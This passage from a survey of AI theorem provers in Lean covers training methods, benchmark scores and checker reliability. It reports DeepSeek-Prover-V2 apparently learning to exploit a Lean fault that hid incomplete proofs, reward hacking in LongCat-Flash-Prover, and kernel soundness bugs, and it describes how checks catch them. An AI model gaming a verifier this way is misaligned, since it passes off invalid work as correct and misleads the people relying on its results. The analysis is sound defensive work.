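He et al. reduced the reward for correct proofs by up to 25%, with larger reductions for proofs the model was already more likely to produce, and took two optimization steps on each batch of proofs instead of one. In a single pass over the 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, an unchanged model solved 7,707, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and the revised method solved 8,065. The unchanged model is the kind of sampling-only control that DeepSeek's reports lack, and it solved over 95% as many theorems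 as the best trained version. The run was short, so longer training might have widened the gap.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce the success rate at large numbers of attempts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning improved V1.5 at every number of attempts tested, and He et al. confirmed a gain at pass@128 on their held-out theorems, from 83.1% to 87.5%. Expert iteration can also reduce the variety of a model's proofs. Lin et al. saw pass@1 rise while pass@32 fell late in both kinds of training, and countered this by averaging the trained model's weights with the base model's.

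Few papers directly compare expert iteration with reinforcement learning. He and colleagues write that their recipe substantially outperforms expert iteration, but their results tables include no expert iteration run. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) compares the two methods, but on a different task, shortening proofs that already work. Reinforcement learning gave better results from a single attempt, while expert iteration kept its outputs more varied and gave better results from 32 attempts.

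### New statements and repaired proofs

Some later provers generate statements to suit their current ability. In STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, a conjecturer proposes conjectures just beyond the prover's reach. *Bourbaki* (2025) explains that the prover attempts these alongside the original training statements, using expert iteration. The conjecturer's role is roughly that of the opponent in board games. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Dong and Ma added it because so few attempts succeed that expert iteration alone soon levels off.

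With 25,600 attempts per problem, STP solved 67.6% of the miniF2F test half. The first Goedel-Prover, which relied on translated statements, solved 64.7% with the same number of attempts. The difference is about seven problems, and the two systems were trained on different data. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) also points out that STP's conjectures tend to collapse onto a few topics and that its constantly changing data can make training unstable.

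Goedel-Prover-V2 builds new statements from its earlier attempts. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns the unsolved part of a failed proof into a separate statement, and a general model writes easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. The 32-billion-parameter prover solved 88.1% of the test half of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But its first training set consisted of proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written, so its score is little evidence of how far a loop could get without the results of DeepSeek's training.

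Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, applied expert iteration to repairing proofs. Their model receives a failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes an analysis and a corrected version. Successful repairs are added to the training data, along with an equal number of proofs that worked at the first attempt. They tested the model on *PutnamBench*, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates. With 256 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 41 of the 660 problems, and the repair-trained version solved 110.

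As a control, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-V2 on its own direct proofs, with about twice as many training examples, and it solved 44 problems. One more round of plain self-training thus added almost nothing to a prover that had already been through several. Training on repairs alone cannot account for the result of the version that solved 110, because that version also repaired proofs during the test, and another model chose which ones to work on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also written the first set of error analyses.

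### General models overtake specialized provers

Since then, general models not fine-tuned specifically as provers have done much better. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro in an agent framework, a program that calls the model repeatedly and keeps track of its work. The framework breaks theorems into lemmas, stores the proved ones for reuse, and returns Lean's error messages to the model. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Gemini alone and Goedel-Prover-V2 each solved none, even with 128 attempts per problem.

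A smaller experiment suggests that the general model benefits because it can improve a proof through repeated revision. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Gemini solved 6 with 128 separate attempts, but 11 when it made one attempt and revised it up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 with separate attempts and 2 with revision. Its training had covered only the first round of correction, so 20 rounds went far beyond what it was trained to do. Kung and colleagues still see a possible role for specialized provers in writing the small formal steps of a larger plan.

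In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found that an elaborate framework is often unnecessary. Their program gives a model a Lean file to edit, search tools and immediate error messages, and keeps it working until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. Now and then the model summarizes its progress and continues with a fresh context. The model's weights never change, so it can learn from failed attempts only through the text it reads.

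The table shows how much PutnamBench scores have changed. The benchmark grew from 644 to 672 Lean problems over this period, and the budgets are not equivalent.

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with self-correction | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Li and colleagues' repair-trained prover | 110 | 256 attempts |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | about $1 on average |
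| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 | one extended attempt |
| Aleph Prover | 672 | about $74 on average |

Aleph Prover was first on the leaderboard as of August 25, 2026, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). With retries on the last two problems, h1 also reached 672, at an estimated $18 per problem. But provers with specialized training can solve many more problems than the table's first three rows show. Seed-Prover 1.5, a trained prover with a much larger search budget, solved 581 problems, according to an early-2026 leaderboard that Li and colleagues reproduce.

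General models may have seen many of the older Putnam problems in training. Moalla and colleagues call most frontier models black boxes and could not measure this exposure. Exposure cannot fully explain the models' scores, because GPT-5.2, which predates the 2025 contest's problems or their solutions, solved all 12 in h1. Neither Moalla and colleagues nor Kung and colleagues describe how much Lean the general models trained on, or whether that training included the models' own checked proofs. Their results show that high scores no longer require a separate proving model, but a general model's developer may have used expert iteration, or reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, before releasing it.

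## What Lean checking guarantees, and what audits found

Expert iteration and reinforcement learning both depend on the checking pipeline to identify correct proofs. If the pipeline accepts a wrong proof, the model trains on it and becomes more likely to repeat the error in the next round.

### Why a formal check is a good filter

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them are correct. A judge that accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones keeps 100 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so almost half of the new training data is wrong. If harder statements reduce the share of correct attempts to 0.1%, the same judge keeps 10 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones. A sound checker keeps no wrong proofs in either case.

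Lean checking is fallible, but language models would struggle to match it. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models evaluate Lean proofs. General models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a top score of 59.8%. Specialized provers did worst, at 24.4%, so being able to write proofs evidently doesn't make a model good at judging them.

Lean's kernel applies the same test to every proof, whether a person or a program wrote it, and is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions. Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Checking a proof also takes less computation than searching for one. In one night, a Lean user known as GasStationManager rechecked nearly all of the 439 miniF2F proofs that Ren and colleagues had published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. DeepSeek had made up to 8,192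 attempts per problem to find them.

However, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel's guarantee covers only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. The statement itself may be wrong, the software around the kernel may misreport the result, or the kernel may have a bug.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The contradictory statement in OpenAI's 2022 announcement was `mathd_train_algebra_217`. The original problem defines f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A ≠ B. The formal version mistakenly assigned both formulas to f. Setting x = 0 then gives B = A, which contradicts the assumption that A ≠ B, so the model could prove the conclusion without doing the intended algebra.

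DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did something similar with `mathd_algebra_275`, a problem in the test half of miniF2F. The problem gives the value of

$$\left(\sqrt[4]{11}\right)^{3x-3} = \tfrac15$$

and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The formal version wrote the root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean read 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis became 1 = 1/5, and V2 used this contradiction to finish the proof. Thomas Zhu reported the error in Rute's *ProverBench* (2025), an online discussion among Lean users, and the maintainers of that version of miniF2F corrected it the same day. Zhu suspected that V2 had learned during training to recognize faulty statements, since another strong prover had missed the contradiction. One example is too little to tell.

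Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, had opened the discussion to examine ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with V2. Readers quickly found errors. One problem claims that for any real number α there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q with

$$\left|\alpha - \frac{p}{q}\right| < \frac{1}{q^2}.$$

This is false for α = −2, because the left side is then always greater than 2 and the right side is at most 1. The mistake was already in the ordinary-language version, so a perfect translation would have kept it.

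About a third of the problems in ProverBench used axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, and many of these were wrong. In one problem, T is a linear function on pairs of integers with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. An axiom in the formal version gave these values to every linear function, including the one that always equals 0, which implies that 0 = 3. Ren and colleagues had reported that V2 solved up to 59.1% of ProverBench, and Rute warned that contradictory axioms might have inflated the score. He was surprised that DeepSeek hadn't screened the benchmark with the tests for false and contradictory statements it had developed for its first prover.

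In a wider audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and in 398 of them a program could certify the defect, for example with a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. Many of the other warnings concern Lean's conventions for operations that are normally undefined. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 when the numbers are natural numbers. These conventions may or may not change the meaning of a particular problem. The same problem can also appear in several versions of a benchmark, so the totals do not give an error rate. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues retested provers on corrected problems, they found that defects can either raise or lower a prover's score.

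In training, a misformalized statement does less direct harm than a wrong proof, because its proof is still valid for the statement as written. But a curriculum with many contradictory statements rewards the model for finding contradictions instead of solving problems. In a revision of their paper, Ren and colleagues gave an example of V2 exploiting contradictory hypotheses in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems.

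### Proofs that never reached the kernel

In a passage titled "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the first version of the V2 paper reported that the 7-billion-parameter V2 model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not, bringing the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues attributed the additional solutions to the smaller model's unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which the larger model did not use.

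The scores gave some reason for suspicion. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems in direct mode but only 11 when it reasoned first, and the large model solved 16 in direct mode. On miniF2F and ProofNet, by contrast, the large model did better than the small one and reasoning helped both.

The day after the release, a Lean user named Wang Jingting pointed out that the two examples in the paper's appendix did not seem to prove anything substantial. Both used a tactic that searches mathlib for a result to finish the goal. When the search fails, the tactic closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. A fault in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, could suppress this warning along with other error messages. Lean then left the theorem out of its record of proved results, so the kernel never accepted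 it.

DeepSeek's pipeline apparently accepted a proof if Lean reported no errors. Huajian Xin, the first author of the V1.5 paper, said that V1.5's checking script had relied on Lean's messages and that V2 should have used the same mechanism.

Finding the cause took about two days of public debugging. Auguste Poiroux checked all the published miniF2F proofs and at first found nothing wrong, because his check also relied on the missing warning. Zhu initially thought two unrelated bugs had coincided, but changed his mind after reproducing the behavior in a fresh installation. He concluded that the small model's supposed new technique helped trigger the fault and that the model had probably learned to exploit it. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three invalid proofs, two for PutnamBench and one for the validation half of miniF2F.

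The filter in expert iteration can spread such an exploit quickly. If a model has no real chance of proving a statement but occasionally writes the exploit, every proof of that statement added to the training data contains the exploit. Reinforcement learning also rewards the exploit. V2 went through both kinds of training, and the published evidence does not show which one spread it.

DeepSeek sent DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 49 PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard. In June 2025 he reported that all 49 had passed SafeVerify, a stricter checker written by GasStationManager. He also found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the score became 47 out of 657, the figure that Lin and colleagues cite. No similar confirmation appeared for the combined total of 62.

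In the revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, but said the large model's outputs did not show this behavior. The claim about the large model is probably not quite right, because DeepSeek had published its miniF2F proofs as that model's work, and the invalid proof was among them. The revised release omits that proof, and the paper's count for that group of validation problems drops from 18 out of 18 to 17. The 88.9% score on the test half still holds, since none of the other published miniF2F proofs failed the stricter checks.

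Other training runs have had much worse problems. The pipeline for LongCat-Flash-Prover, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem's definition was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), this led to severe reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. After 100 training steps, 1,003 of 1,024 sampled proofs passed Lean's basic check. The developers then added a program that inspects proofs for cheating and trained a model with the repaired reward. Only 715 of that model's proofs passed the basic check after 96 steps, but a higher share were valid. A rising pass rate is therefore poor evidence of progress unless someone has also tested the pipeline.

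These two cases show that rewards from proof assistants are free of reward hacking, as Ulusan and colleagues describe them, only when the rest of the pipeline is as reliable as the kernel.

### Which checks would have caught the fault

In his list of recommendations for DeepSeek, Rute went through four checks and considered whether each would have exposed the invalid V2 proofs.

| Check | What it does | Would it have caught the V2 fault? |
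|---|---|---|
| Build the files | Compiles every proof and reports errors and warnings | No, because Lean reported neither an error nor an incomplete proof |
| List the axioms | Shows the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, which should include only Lean's three standard axioms | Yes, because Lean would have replied that the theorem did not exist |
| Run lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Not alone, because Lean had never stored the theorem |
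| Compare with a reference statement | Confirms that the file proves the required theorem | Yes, because the theorem was missing |

SafeVerify combines the last three checks, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. GasStationManager adapted it to Lean 4.9.0, and the adapted version rejected the invalid miniF2F proof because the theorem was missing.

Using only one of these checks would be risky. While investigating V2, Zhu found a separate, newer fault in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the axiom list report that an incomplete proof used no axioms. Building the file did produce an error in that case, but a build had not caught V2's proofs, which the axiom list would have caught.

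Comparing a file with a reference statement also protects against changes to the theorem's meaning. Lean lets users define their own notation, and one participant in the discussion wrote a file that appeared to prove √2 = 2 by redefining the square root. SafeVerify rejected it because the theorem no longer matched the reference. The comparison matters most when a model can write text before the theorem, as in LongCat-Flash-Prover's original setup.

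Lean's official guidance now recommends a similar tool, called comparator, for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates the code and limits what it can do. It then exports the proof, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and compares the result with a trusted statement. According to its Reservoir page, it can also run nanoda as a second kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator would have caught the V2 fault, although SafeVerify caught it with the same kind of comparison against a reference.

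Some proofs use compiled code for long calculations, so readers have to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Readers can identify these proofs from the axiom list, but neither lean4checker nor comparator can check them. A strict pipeline therefore has to reject them, even if some are correct.

That trade makes sense for expert iteration. Rute (2025) argued that a standard checker could wrongly reject a few proofs but must never accept a wrong one. In the example with 10,000 attempts, rejecting 5 of the 100 correct proofs would leave 95 good training examples, while accepting 1% of the 9,900 wrong proofs would add 99 bad ones. Lean's guidance reserves comparator for high-risk uses such as prize competitions. GasStationManager argued that developers should use the safest available checks during training, even if they are slower, because fixing the problem after a long run costs more.

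### Bugs in the kernel

Stricter pipelines still rely on Lean's kernel. In 2026, people using AI found several soundness bugs in the kernel that could make it accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any theorem.

On July 22, Lean released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator was not vulnerable.

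Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. According to Lean (2026), the exploit could work even when a user ran comparator. Lean fixed the bug in version 4.32.2.

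The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, according to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the proof exploited an unrelated one that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Lean4lean shared the original bug because its code for these definitions was adapted from the official kernel. A second checker gives less protection when it copies the first one's code, and users need to keep both up to date.

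Version 4.33.0 fixed further soundness bugs. According to Lean, some of them also affected comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda. In September, version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False` (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after searching for them with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs.

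Independent checkers would have helped with each of these three bugs, though no single checker is known to have been safe from all of them. Nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one kernel bug, but it accepted the false proof based on the other kernel bug. Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have that second bug. The memory bug did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime.

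Faults outside the kernel can also produce a convincing false result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits shows Lean's editor displaying its usual check marks beside a meaningless proof of the theorem. The company found the cause, a fault in a low-level text-handling function, while testing AI-assisted code review. Lean 4.34.0 includes the fix.

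None of these bugs turned up in a known expert iteration run. People went looking for them or deliberately built exploits, and the three bugs fixed in September required specially constructed input rather than ordinary Lean source code. A prover sampling ordinary proofs is therefore much less likely to hit such a bug than to hit the V2 fault, which a single tactic in an otherwise normal proof could help trigger. But general models that find kernel bugs can also write Lean proofs, so a training loop built around them would need stronger protection.

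Lean's developers pushed a fix for the bug behind the Collatz disproof one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of it. Version 4.34.0 also added several defensive checks, including one that makes the kernel verify some of the rules it generates.

After a fix, developers can recheck the proofs in their training data and remove any that fail, although changing Lean versions also breaks some valid proofs. When one user moved V2's miniF2F proofs from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because mathlib had renamed the results they used.
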